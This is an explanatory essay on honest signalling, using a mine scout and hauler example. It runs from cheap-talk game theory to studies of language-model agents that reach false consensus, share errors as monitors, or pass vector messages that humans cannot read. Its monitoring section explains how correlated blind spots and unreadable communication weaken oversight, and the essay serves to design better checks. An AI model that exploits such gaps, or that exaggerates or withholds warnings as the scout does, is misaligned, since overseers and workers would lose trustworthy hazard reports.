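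At b = 0.1, the scout sends one letter for concentrations below 0.3 and another for everything above, and the hauler sets the fan to 0.15 or 0.65. Without the bias, as before, the boundary would be 0.5 and the settings 0.25 and 0.75. The bias widens the "high" label to cover 70 per cent of tunnels, so the hauler responds to it less strongly. Although the scout would like to overstate danger to get more ventilation, the fan in a tunnel with the maximum concentration runs at 0.65 instead of the 0.75 it would reach with an unbiased scout.

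The labels in this code lose detail, especially at the dangerous end of the scale, where the ranges are widest. Still, no report is false, since the hauler knows that "high" means anything above 0.3.

The bias also hurts the scout. Its average loss is the hauler's loss plus b², or 0.041 when b = 0.1. If the scout could commit to reporting exact readings, its average loss would be only 0.01. But the hauler wouldn't believe such a promise, because the scout could gain by exaggerating each time.

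An informative code isn't guaranteed even when the bias is small. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) points out that every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores uninformative messages, as in the pooling described earlier. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, communication can't improve on babbling.

On the other hand, separate grades of danger can make honesty easier. Wolitzky considers concentrations that can be only 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. The scout must then exaggerate by at least ¼ if it exaggerates at all, which benefits the scout only if its bias is greater than ⅛. With a smaller bias, exact reports are stable.

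### A warning that the hauler ignores

By the same reasoning, a scout that always knew whether a tunnel held gas would have no reason to lie when reporting "gas" or "clear", even if it had far more to lose than the hauler, as long as both did better by staying out of gas and entering clear tunnels. The scout can have a reason to lie when the evidence is uncertain.

Suppose the hauler loses 1 from entering gas, the scout loses 20, and each gains 1 from a clear passage. In 70 per cent of tunnels, the scout knows that the air is clear, and in 5 per cent it knows that there is gas. The other 25 per cent are hazy, and one hazy tunnel in five holds gas. By the rule for heeding a doubtful warning, the hauler should turn back when the probability of gas exceeds 1/2, while the scout would like it to turn back above 1/21. The probability in a hazy tunnel is 1/5, so the scout wants the hauler to turn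 back there, but the hauler does better by going in.

If the hauler obeyed A, the scout would send A for haze as well as for certain gas. Only a third of the tunnels labelled A would then hold gas. That is below the hauler's threshold, so it would do better to enter anyway.

| What the scout warns of | Hauler's best response to A | Hauler's average earnings | Scout's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
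| Certain gas only | Stay out | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Certain gas and haze | Enter | 0.80 | −1.10 |

The scout and the hauler would both earn more if the scout sent A only when it was certain of gas. But if the hauler obeyed A, the scout would avoid an average loss of 3.2 by sending it for a hazy tunnel too. Adding a separate letter for certain gas wouldn't help, because the scout would also use that letter for haze. The hauler therefore ignores every warning, even when the scout knows the tunnel is full of gas. The label still carries some information about gas, but too little to change what the hauler does.

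A scout may be able to compare two dangers honestly even when it can't report honestly on either one. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants a buyer to buy one of two goods but doesn't mind which. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for either good alone, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. In his example, that comparison raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer. A scout that earned a fee whenever the hauler entered one of two tunnels could likewise say honestly which was safer. However, even a slight preference for one tunnel could give the scout a reason to lie, and the hauler couldn't learn from the comparison whether both tunnels were deadly.

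### Learning agents with competing rewards

Most research on emergent communication in learning agents uses fully cooperative settings, where such conflicts don't arise. Peters (2025) notes this in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems* and proposes more work on agents whose goals only partly align. Some earlier work has studied such agents, including a 2021 paper by Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues on emergent communication under competition.

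Peters also argues that existing measures of listening capture how strongly a message influences the receiver's action, but not the receiver's ability to assess the message and reject it. A hauler that ignored a scout's exaggerated warnings would therefore score poorly, while the deceived robots that approached blue light would score well.

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) studied language-model agents with conflicting interests over what to agree on. Each of 36 agents in a network had to choose red or blue. Usually, half the agents preferred red and half preferred blue. If all 36 agreed within 50 rounds, those that preferred the chosen colour earned £0.20 each and the others £0.15. Otherwise, none earned anything. Agents could see only their neighbours' choices. Depending on the condition, they could send messages to the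 whole network, to their neighbours or to nobody.

Six open models reached agreement in only 165 of 2,160 games (7.6 per cent), while ChatGPT 5.6-sol did so in 129 of 180 (72 per cent). The two totals cover different mixes of conditions, so they aren't strictly comparable. Jones and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's success partly to lower stubbornness, which they measure by how long an agent keeps its preferred colour when most of its neighbours show the other. ChatGPT also followed the majority more closely and put more information about its neighbours into its messages. But it never reached agreement when the network consisted of nine tight groups of four and the agents couldn't send messages.

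The colours stood for nothing, so the experiment measures agreement under conflict and doesn't show whether the agents would warn each other truthfully. But if red meant "gas" and blue meant "clear", agents under the same payoffs would earn as much for agreeing on the wrong label as on the right one. An agent with a good sensor would lose money by holding out against a mistaken majority, because agents earn nothing if the disagreement lasts.

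### Costs, reputation and checking

Attaching a penalty to signals can discourage exaggeration. In the example with the hazy tunnels, suppose the scout loses 4 each time it sends A. Sending A for haze saves it only 3.2, so it stops doing so, but sending A for certain gas saves it 20 and is still worthwhile. The hauler can then trust the warning, and the scout averages −0.30 after the penalty, which is better than −1.10. The penalty has to be between 3.2 and 20. If it were higher, the scout would never send A.

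Penalizing signals does not help when a scout already prefers to stay silent. When Mitri and colleagues deducted 0.04 points for each time step that a robot spent signalling, the relationship between relatedness and reliability stayed much the same. Unrelated robots already had a reason not to reveal food, and the penalty could only strengthen it.

A penalty for false warnings alone would not burden true ones. Jiang describes cheap talk as the extreme case where lying carries no penalty, and truthful disclosure as the opposite extreme, where the penalty is infinite. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with the cases in between. But to penalise a false gas warning, someone has to find out whether the tunnel held gas. Even a scout that couldn't lie might be able to withhold what it knew.

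Reputation could discourage lying if agents meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Floreano and colleagues mention reputation as one possible reason humans cooperate with non-relatives. The direction of a likely bias also affects which reports deserve trust. Jiang summarises a model by Morgan and Stocken in which investors don't know whether a stock analyst has a motive to overpraise shares. Analysts can then communicate bad news credibly, but not good news. By the same reasoning, if a scout may be exaggerating danger, the hauler has more reason to believe an all-clear than a warning.

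Reputation is hard to build when feedback is poor. A hauler that obeys a false warning stays out and never discovers that the tunnel was clear. Withheld warnings are hard to detect when the hazard is rare. If 1 per cent of tunnels hold gas, a scout that always signals "clear" has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being right about all of its first 100 tunnels.

The hauler could instead check the scout's reports with its own sensor. That gives it evidence the scout doesn't control, but *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that giving the receiver private information can make the sender's messages less informative. The scout's labels may therefore get worse, so a designer should judge a second sensor by how well the hauler does with both sources.

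The hauler can also ask two scouts and compare their answers. Wolitzky shows that this can produce full honesty if the hauler has a response that both scouts dislike and uses it whenever they disagree. A scout that expects the other to tell the truth then does best by telling the truth too. He notes that it isn't necessarily realistic to assume a response that bad for both exists. The threat is also harder to use when noisy sensors can make honest scouts disagree. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, finds that full honesty is impossible if the code must withstand such noise, but that consulting senders with small and opposite biases still helps. Comparing answers also can't reveal an error that both scouts make, such as mistaking dusty haze for gas.

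## Language-model agents: inherited words and agreement that nobody checks

Two scouts are especially likely to make the same errors if they are copies of one language model. They often label tunnels with ordinary words they learned from text, such as "unsafe", "gas" and "clear", rather than with an arbitrary symbol like the letter A. An engineer can therefore read their warnings without compiling a dictionary. But a scout can still apply a familiar word to the wrong tunnels, and a group of scouts can agree on a word even if none of them has examined a tunnel.

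### Words learned by hearsay

Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem (how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own) for programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. It could follow instructions such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world because Winograd himself had written the code that tied "red" and "block" to features of the simulated objects.

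Harnad argues that a learner doesn't need direct experience of everything it has a word for. Someone who knows horses and stripes by sight, and hears that a zebra is a striped horse, could recognise a zebra the first time they saw one. In 2001, Angelo Cangelosi and Harnad called this "symbolic theft" and contrasted it with "sensorimotor toil", in which the learner acquires a category by trial and error. In their simulations, foragers had to sort mushrooms, and those that learned a new category by hearsay outcompeted those that learned it by toil. Hearsay is also useful for learning about hazards, since a hauler that learns about gas by trial and error has to drive into it.

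Learning a word from a description ("theft") depends on having learned other words through experience ("toil"). Describing a zebra as a striped horse is useless to someone who has no experience of horses or stripes, or of anything else that could explain those words. A language model trained only on text has learned every word from other words. The people who wrote the text had the experience, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to give the model's words meaning.

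### The dispute over text-trained models

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a vector and learns by predicting what comes next in a text. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vectors aren't arbitrary in the way that the scout's A is. But the patterns that shape them link words to other words. A sceptic can accept that "unsafe" and "dangerous" have similar vectors and still say that neither word is connected to any danger.

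Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models have the missing connection. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An internal state refers to something in the world if it has the right causal link to that thing and the right history, in which the link helps to explain why the state persisted.
2. People in contact with the world wrote the training text, so its patterns depend partly on how the world is.
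3. Developers often train a model further on human ratings of its answers. Where raters favour true answers, this training preserves internal states that help the model get the world right.
4. Some of the model's states therefore stand in the required relation to things outside the text.

This account, like Dretske's and Millikan's accounts of alarms, makes content depend on history. It also implies that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

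Coelho Mollo and Millière take no position on whether such models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that this leaves unclear what grounding achieves. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) makes the more limited claim that models may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on human language. He adds that participants in the debate have not sufficiently explained how a trained model could store and use such reference, given that the relevant information is spread over many numbers that also serve other purposes.

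This dispute matters less for hazard labels than one might expect. Suppose the defenders are right, and a model's term "carbon monoxide" refers to carbon monoxide. A person who has read about the gas can refer to it too, but can't tell whether a room contains any, because it has no smell. The model's label for a tunnel likewise depends on its input, such as a sensor log, an image or another agent's message. If the log records haze but not gas, "unsafe" can track the haze at best. If the sceptics are right instead, a model given a gas meter's readings could still track the gas, because tracking only requires it to output "unsafe" whenever the readings are high and "safe" whenever they are low.

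### Naming games with no right answer

Groups of language models can settle on shared names without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with a naming game for 24 agents. In each interaction, two randomly selected agents each choose one of ten letters. Both scores rise if the letters match and fall by the same amount if they don't. An agent's prompt lists both players' choices and the resulting scores from its last five interactions. The prompt doesn't mention a wider population, and nothing rewards agreement across the group.

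Populations of all four models converged on a single letter. Three of the models did so within 15 rounds across the population, while Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced, took longer. Populations also converged with 200 agents and with all 26 letters available.

Populations settled on some letters much more often than others, although all the letters were equally good. This was partly because individual agents had preferences. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most began with A, and the population always settled on it. But groups also developed biases when individual agents had none. In one test with only the letters M and Q, agents showed no significant preference in their first two interactions. They repeated a successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a failure 97.3 per cent of the time. In the third interaction, agents that had experienced one particular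 pair of failures chose M with probability 0.848. After the same history with the letters swapped, they chose Q with probability only 0.451. The favoured letter then succeeded more often, which made it even more common. Testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

Once a population had settled on a letter, it kept using it indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority of agents that always used the other letter. The minority converted everyone else if it exceeded a critical size; otherwise the population remained mixed. The critical size was larger when the population tended to favour the established letter. Earlier theoretical models had predicted a critical size of between 10 and 40 per cent of the population, and an experiment with people had supported 25 per cent.

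An agent's score in these games depends only on the two agents' choices, so no letter is correct or mistaken, and agreement on one can't show that labels track anything in the world. Suppose the two names were "safe" and "unsafe", and the agents had to choose one for a tunnel that nobody had inspected. If they behaved as they did with letters, they would agree unanimously, and a determined minority could reverse the label without any change in the tunnel. People might then enter the tunnel because the log called it "safe".

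### Which model's label wins

Real systems often combine a strong model with cheaper ones. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, tested which model's label such a mixture would adopt. Each population had 24 agents, eight from each of three models in one family. At the start, each agent's memory held 20 copies of its own model's label, a meaningless string such as "fmhja". In each interaction, a speaker said one label, and a listener added it to its memory and dropped the oldest entry. The prompt did not mention a reward or a goal of reaching agreement.

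In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's and then the weakest's. With two models and 12 agents of each, the larger model's label won 67 per cent of trials for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81 per cent for Claude 5 and 83 per cent for Qwen 3.5. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of trials, fairly close to the third expected by chance.

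Minegishi and colleagues explain the result with a version of the replicator equation from the section on conventions. If xₖ is the share of agents' output that consists of label k, then

rate of change of xₖ = xₖ × (wₖxₖ − average)

where the average is the sum of wxₗ² over all labels l, using each label's own w. The number w is the "assertion strength" of the model that started with the label. It describes how strongly a model favours whichever label is most common in its memory. A model with w = 0 would repeat each label in proportion to how often it had heard it. For the three Gemma 4 models, the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, in order of size.

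With two labels, the first grows whenever w₁x₁ is greater than w₂x₂. Using the strengths of the largest and smallest Gemma models, the larger model's label would grow once it had more than 2.52 / (2.52 + 3.44), or 42 per cent, of the total. It could therefore spread from a minority position, but not if the other label held more than 58 per cent. The equation's predictions for the Gemma populations correlated with the measured changes at only 0.65, so it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

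The larger models can't have prevailed because they had better information, since there were no facts for the labels to track. In a mine, their influence would help if they also had better information. But if a small model had the only gas sensor, the same process could replace its accurate label with one that a larger model had repeated more consistently.

### Measuring agreement and accuracy separately

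When a task has a right answer, we can check whether a group's agreement is correct. Vera (2026) did this in *Lexical Consensus* with agents much simpler than language models. The same fixed visual network gave every agent numerical summaries of photographs, and the agents learned invented words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal". In the simplest design, an agent averaged the summaries it had seen for each word, then gave a new photograph the word with the closest average.

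Vera measured unanimity, the share of photographs to which all agents gave the same word. He also measured consensus accuracy, which is how often the agents' word matched a hidden answer key when at least 70 per cent of them agreed on it.

| Condition | Unanimity | Consensus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents received feedback from the group (6 rounds) | 97.8% | 100% |
| No feedback (100 rounds) | 93.3% | 98.3% |

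The agents agreed almost as well without feedback, because they shared a visual network that already separated the categories. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that they had checked one another. If the network had been unable to tell two kinds of photograph apart, all the agents would have had the same difficulty. The accuracy measure also leaves out photographs on which the agents were divided, and in a mine the cases they disagreed on might include the most dangerous tunnels.

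Vera warns that a population "can agree on the wrong label, or collapse into a single label". In addition to agreement, he calculates the mutual information between photographs and words as a share of its maximum. This score can detect a collapse into one word, but detecting a shared mistake requires the answer key, because the score depends only on how much the agents disagree about each photograph and how varied their words are overall. If they are unanimous on every photograph and use more than one word, the score is 1, whether or not their words match the answer key. Scouts that all followed the haze would get a perfect score in the dusty mine.

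In another test, Vera scrambled the link between photographs and their summaries. A single agent's accuracy fell to zero, well below the one-third expected from guessing, because the agent had systematically swapped the three words. Readers can correct for a swap like this among invented words by redefining them, but if "safe" and "unsafe" were swapped, a reader who relied on their ordinary meanings would be wrong every time.

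Vera's results also suggest that "unsafe" may be hard to learn from examples, because it groups gas with flooding, which may look nothing alike. After five examples per word, the simplest agents named 94.3 per cent of photographs correctly when each word covered one category, 84.7 per cent when it covered two similar categories, and 53.0 per cent when it covered two very different ones.

### Debates that end too early

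People often have teams of language models discuss a problem before answering, hoping the models will correct one another. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks with known answers, including medical questions, financial calculations and programming. In most of the non-programming tasks, agents first answered alone, then saw one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own answers for up to five rounds.

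The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong. Pitre and colleagues used language models to label the errors in the records of the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round. They found premature consensus, in which agents settle on an answer without adequately checking it, in 1,913 of these records (59.6 per cent).

Successful teams might also agree too soon, so that figure alone doesn't show that premature consensus distinguishes failure from success. Pitre and colleagues therefore compared 500 successful debates with failures from the same six sets of non-programming tasks.

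| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Kept a wrong framing after correction | 8% | 60% |
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Individual mistakes were about equally common in both groups, but failed teams were much less likely to recover from them. The comparison may exaggerate the gap because the labelling model didn't know the outcome of the successful debates, while the instructions for labelling failures presupposed that something had gone wrong.

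Changes in the teams' answers, which don't depend on those labels, also show how hard it was to recover from a wrong majority. The first majority was wrong in about 61 per cent of debates, and only a third of those debates ended with the right answer. When the first majority was right, the team kept the right answer nine times out of ten. A correct minority failed to persuade the team in 13.5 per cent of debates and succeeded in 5.8 per cent.

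Letting agents retrieve documents helped more than adding agents. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Increasing the team from three to seven agents made no significant difference. The agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since it rose even when they were wrong.

### Why wrong answers spread

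Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, isolated the effect of other agents' answers on a model's own. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models changed 62.9 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones, up from 15.6 per cent in the baseline. When all six gave the right answer, models corrected 51.5 per cent of their wrong answers, up from 32.7 per cent.

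Qu and colleagues point out that the two groups of questions differ. The questions that a model first got wrong were probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped. When all its peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5 per cent of its right answers, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18.4 per cent. All four models were small, so the figures may not apply to stronger ones.

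Following a unanimous group of six peers can be sensible if each examined the question separately and is usually right, because their agreement is then strong evidence. But six copies of one model, or six agents that read the same mistaken report, may provide little more evidence than one agent, and a model that sees only their answers can't distinguish them from independent peers.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim through teams of agents that reused one another's output. They define false consensus as the share of agents that have adopted a false claim staying above a set threshold for a set number of rounds. An agent can adopt a claim without repeating it if its conclusion depends on the claim. For example, a planner that routes the hauler through tunnel 6 has adopted "tunnel 6 is clear", even if the plan doesn't mention gas.

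In their model, each message from an agent that has adopted the claim has a probability β of passing it on. If an agent hears from k such colleagues in a round, its chance of adopting the claim is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

For teams in which every agent heard from every other, the best fit was β = 0.37, so an agent with three mistaken colleagues would adopt the error in one round with probability 1 − 0.63³, or 75 per cent. The fitted chance of dropping the error was only 2.5 per cent per round. The error eventually reached between 82 and 100 per cent of agents, depending on who received whose messages.

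A group can agree on a falsehood that most of its members initially doubted. In classical models of opinion, people move towards an average of the views they hear, so everyone stays within the group's initial range of opinions. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small language models changed their confidence in a statement after hearing from a peer, and found that they sometimes moved outside that range. Some also drifted slightly towards belief with each exchange. If the group's average confidence starts at 0.2 and each step adds 0.01, it reaches certainty after 80 steps, whether or not the statement is true.

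Dhayalkar used the measured rules to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. Populations based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims, and the pattern of connections between agents explained almost none of the outcome. The pattern mattered more in Xie and colleagues' experiments, which tracked a planted claim through shared work, whereas Dhayalkar simulated beliefs about general facts. Changing the connections did not reliably protect the group in either study.

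### Monitors that miss the same hazards

An operator might use three language models as monitors and stop work if any of them reports a hazard. Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of hazards. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same hazard 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the monitors are identical and receive the same input, they all miss the same hazards, so the three together still miss 10 per cent.

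Most real teams probably fall between these extremes. Suppose some hazards are invisible to all three monitors, while their misses on the rest are independent. If each monitor still misses 10 per cent overall, the results are as follows.

| Hazards invisible to all three | Hazards that all three miss | Number missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 11 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 50 |
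| 10% | 10% | 100 |

If monitors share a blind spot covering 1 per cent of hazards, joint misses become about 11 times as common. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot can't bring the rate of joint misses below 1 per cent.

Monitors that each read the previous monitor's verdict can miss the same hazards even when they have no common blind spot. Suppose each monitor alone misses 10 per cent of hazards, but one that detects a hazard drops its warning half the time if the previous monitor reported "clear". After the first monitor misses a hazard, the second also reports "clear" with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent. If it does, the third has the same probability of reporting "clear". All three therefore miss 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 3 per cent, of hazards, about 30 times as many as if they had worked separately.

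Question-answering tests suggest that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97 per cent of the time on one collection of tests. After allowing for other features, models from the same developer agreed on their errors more often than other models did, by 6.6 percentage points in a comparison of 349 models and by 2.2 points in a comparison of 71. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Upgrading every monitor might therefore reduce the number of misses but make the remaining ones more alike.

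These figures don't directly give the rate at which monitors fail together. If the only verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", two wrong monitors always agree, so the important figure is how often both are wrong about the same case. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a closer measure. Each model answers each question five times, which gives 25 pairings for any two models. The measure is the number of pairings in which both give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. For hazards that should be judged "unsafe", two independent monitors that each miss 10 per cent would score 0.01 / 0.19, or about 5 per cent, and two that miss exactly the same hazards would score 100 per cent.

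Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either, because some cases are hard for all of them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and every model got the same 160 wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer. If they had guessed at random among the wrong answers, about 23 per cent of the models would have chosen the most popular one. Errors in the answer key could account for some of the 160, and the models are now old.

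Evidence that mixed teams do better is limited. Pitre and colleagues suggest that teams built from one model share blind spots, but their mixed and single-model teams answered different questions, so the results can't be compared directly. In the negotiations that Yao and colleagues studied, a pair of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini achieved 79.8 per cent of the best joint reward when goals conflicted most, compared with 63.7 and 68.2 per cent for pairs of the same model. This benefit in negotiation may not extend to detecting hazards.

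### Messages without words

Some language-model agents pass their internal numbers directly to one another instead of exchanging words. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods for doing this. The sender may transmit the vectors that represent its input, the output of an intermediate layer, or the stored results that it uses to continue a text. This can save time and preserve uncertainty or alternatives that the sender would lose by choosing particular words.

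Liu estimates that one token (a word or part of a word) carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the vector behind it can hold more than 40,000. The larger figure is a capacity, so the vector may contain less useful information than that. Some of that information could concern a hazard that the sender would have left out of a written message, but a person reading the log couldn't tell whether it did.

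An inspector can at least compare a written "unsafe" with a gas meter, but to check a vector they must first find out how it varies with gas and what the receiver does in response. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists communication that gradually becomes unreadable to humans among the possible failures of such systems. Abbreviations such as "@L12gA" from the Veyru rescue are a step in that direction.

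Vector messages may also make shared errors more likely. According to Liu, they work best when sender and receiver use the same base model or compatible designs. An operator who chose matching monitors for this reason would get models that tend to make the same mistakes.

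## How to test a label against real hazards

An operator whose monitors share a blind spot can't find it by comparing the monitors with one another. Someone has to find out another way whether each tunnel holds gas, then check the labels against the result. The scout's label A needs the same check, since it may track gas, haze or something nobody has thought of.

### Measuring the hazard without the agents

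An independent measurement can come from an instrument, from records of injuries or faults, or from a tester who puts the hazard there.

A gas meter has to sample the air in the same tunnel and at the same time as the scout, because gas disperses. It should also work on a different principle from the scout's sensor. If both measured gas by how much light the air absorbed, dust would cause false readings in both. Whoever reads the meter shouldn't know which letter the scout sent, since knowing could sway a borderline reading.

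Injury records are not fully independent of the labels, because they depend on what the agents did. Suppose 100 tunnels in 1,000 hold gas, and the scout sends A as a warning in 90 of those and in 45 of the clear ones, and B in the rest. If the hauler avoids every tunnel labelled A, it enters the 865 labelled B and meets gas in ten of them. The records then show ten injuries after B and none after A, so an analyst who counted injuries by label would wrongly conclude that A marked the safest tunnels. Correcting this requires putting gas meters in the tunnels the hauler avoided, or at least in a random sample of them.

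A tester who releases the gas knows which tunnels hold it, but a staged hazard may differ from a natural one.

Asking another AI model whether the tunnel was dangerous takes less work, but it doesn't give an independent answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten language models that judged other systems' outputs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis did not account for the shared errors.

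Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were also correlated between language models and decision models, another kind of automatic judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may reflect ambiguous marking rules or disagreement among the human raters, but the data can't separate the causes.

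Judges from the same family as the model they check are a particular problem. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it marks wrong answers as right when it would have given them itself. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B answered 66.5 per cent of factual questions correctly when the prompt included a misleading appeal to authority. Adding an auditor from the same family raised accuracy only to 74 per cent. An auditor from another developer did better on three of the four biases tested.

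Task reward and agreement also fail as tests of a label, since scouts that followed haze earned the full reward in training and agreed perfectly with each other in the dusty mine. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For a hazard label, the trusted examples are tunnels with meter readings.

### Association with the measured hazard

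Once the tester has the readings, they can count misses and false alarms and calculate the mutual information between letter and gas. A small sample will usually show a little mutual information even when the two are unrelated. To account for this, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, use a permutation test, which shuffles the values at random many times and recalculates the mutual information each time. If the original result is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, the sample provides little evidence of a link.

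When messages are strings of symbols, the tester also has to find out which part of the string matters. *Speaking Your Language* (2024) compiles a dictionary automatically, by measuring how much more often a piece of a message occurs with a given meaning than chance would predict. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, look for stricter rules:

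1. Sort the messages into groups according to one attribute of the picture, such as its first shape.
2. In each group, find the positions in the message that always hold the same symbol.
3. If several positions change together, treat them as one combination.
4. Discard positions that hold the same symbol in every group.

They tried this on messages about pairs of simple shapes. In one version, seven of the ten positions in the messages never changed. One of the remaining patterns meant that both shapes were filled in but different, without identifying which was which. No message indicated how the shapes were placed relative to each other. An engineer would want to know about an omission like that, and finding it by hand would take much longer.

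Speakers with eight rules led listeners to the right picture 36.0 per cent of the time, but speakers with ten rules did so only 27.4 per cent of the time, so having more rules did not mean better communication. On photographs of people, animals and round objects, listeners succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, even though the structure of the messages was almost unrelated to the attributes the analysts had listed.

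ASRD can only find meanings that the analyst thought to list. An analyst who recorded haze but not gas could get a simple rule for haze and no hint that gas was missing from the list. The method also examines only the sender's messages, so it doesn't show whether the receiver uses them.

ASRD's treatment of rare messages is a more serious problem for warnings. For the shapes, Vanderplaetse and colleagues dropped as an outlier any message that made up less than 15 per cent of a speaker's messages for the same combination of attributes. If a scout missed gas one time in ten, this filter would delete every miss, and ASRD could report that A always accompanies gas. Without the filter, a single miss would break the requirement that the symbol never change, and ASRD would find no rule. Counting misses and false alarms avoids both problems.

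### Varying the gas and the haze separately

If gas and haze always occur together, the tester can't tell from association alone which one the label tracks. The tester can separate them by creating all four combinations: releasing hazy gas, filtering the haze out of the gas, blowing dust into a clear tunnel, and leaving the tunnel alone. Suppose the tester runs 300 trials of each, in random order, and the scout sends A at these rates.

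| | Haze | No haze | Effect of haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 96% | 5% | 91 points |
| No gas | 94% | 3% | 91 points |
| Effect of gas | 2 points | 2 points | |

The label follows haze, since adding haze raises the warning rate by 91 percentage points and adding gas raises it by 2. Neither effect depends on whether the other factor is present. With 300 trials of each combination, the 95 per cent margin of error on each average effect is about 2.3 points, so the effect of gas could be due to chance.

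Ordinary records would not have shown this. In a mine where gas and haze always occur together, the records would contain only the 96 and 3 per cent cells, and the scout would look like an excellent gas detector. Even if a tenth of the gas were colourless, the scout would catch 87 per cent of gas overall (0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 5) while missing 95 per cent of the colourless gas.

The tester should look at all four rates as well as the averages. Suppose another scout warned in 96 per cent of tunnels with gas and haze, 5 per cent with gas alone, 4 per cent with haze alone and 3 per cent with neither. This scout rarely warns unless both are present, so it misses colourless gas as badly as the first scout does. But the average effect would be 47 points for gas and 46 for haze, so a tester who looked only at the averages could wrongly conclude that the label partly follows each one separately.

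The test separates only the cues that the tester varies. If the tester released gas only in the mornings, the label might be tracking the time of day. Randomizing the order of trials rules that out, but a cue that comes with the release itself, such as the hiss of a valve, needs its own control. Testing every combination of cues soon requires many trials, since five cues that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations. The tester therefore has to choose the most plausible cues to test, and the training data are a good place to look for them.

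### Inputs with nothing in them

Another test gives the scout an input with no tunnel in it, such as random noise or a blank camera image. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), agents trained on real pictures could communicate about noise, as agents in the earlier image games could. They did about as well with noise as with pairs of pictures that they could tell apart only by grasping the concepts.

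For a warning, the letter the scout sends when its input is empty matters more. If a dead sensor makes the scout send B, the hauler will treat every sensor failure as an all-clear. The tester can check this in minutes, without any gas.

### Signalling and listening

A label can pass all these tests and still not affect what the hauler does. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if another agent's message changes its behaviour.

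Lowe and colleagues showed, using pairs of neural networks, that agents can signal even when no other agent responds to the signals. In each round, both agents saw a new random table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then chose actions simultaneously. Their interests only partly overlapped. The researchers measured the mutual information between each agent's message and its own next action, in games with two, four or eight actions per agent.

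| Condition | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered normally | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

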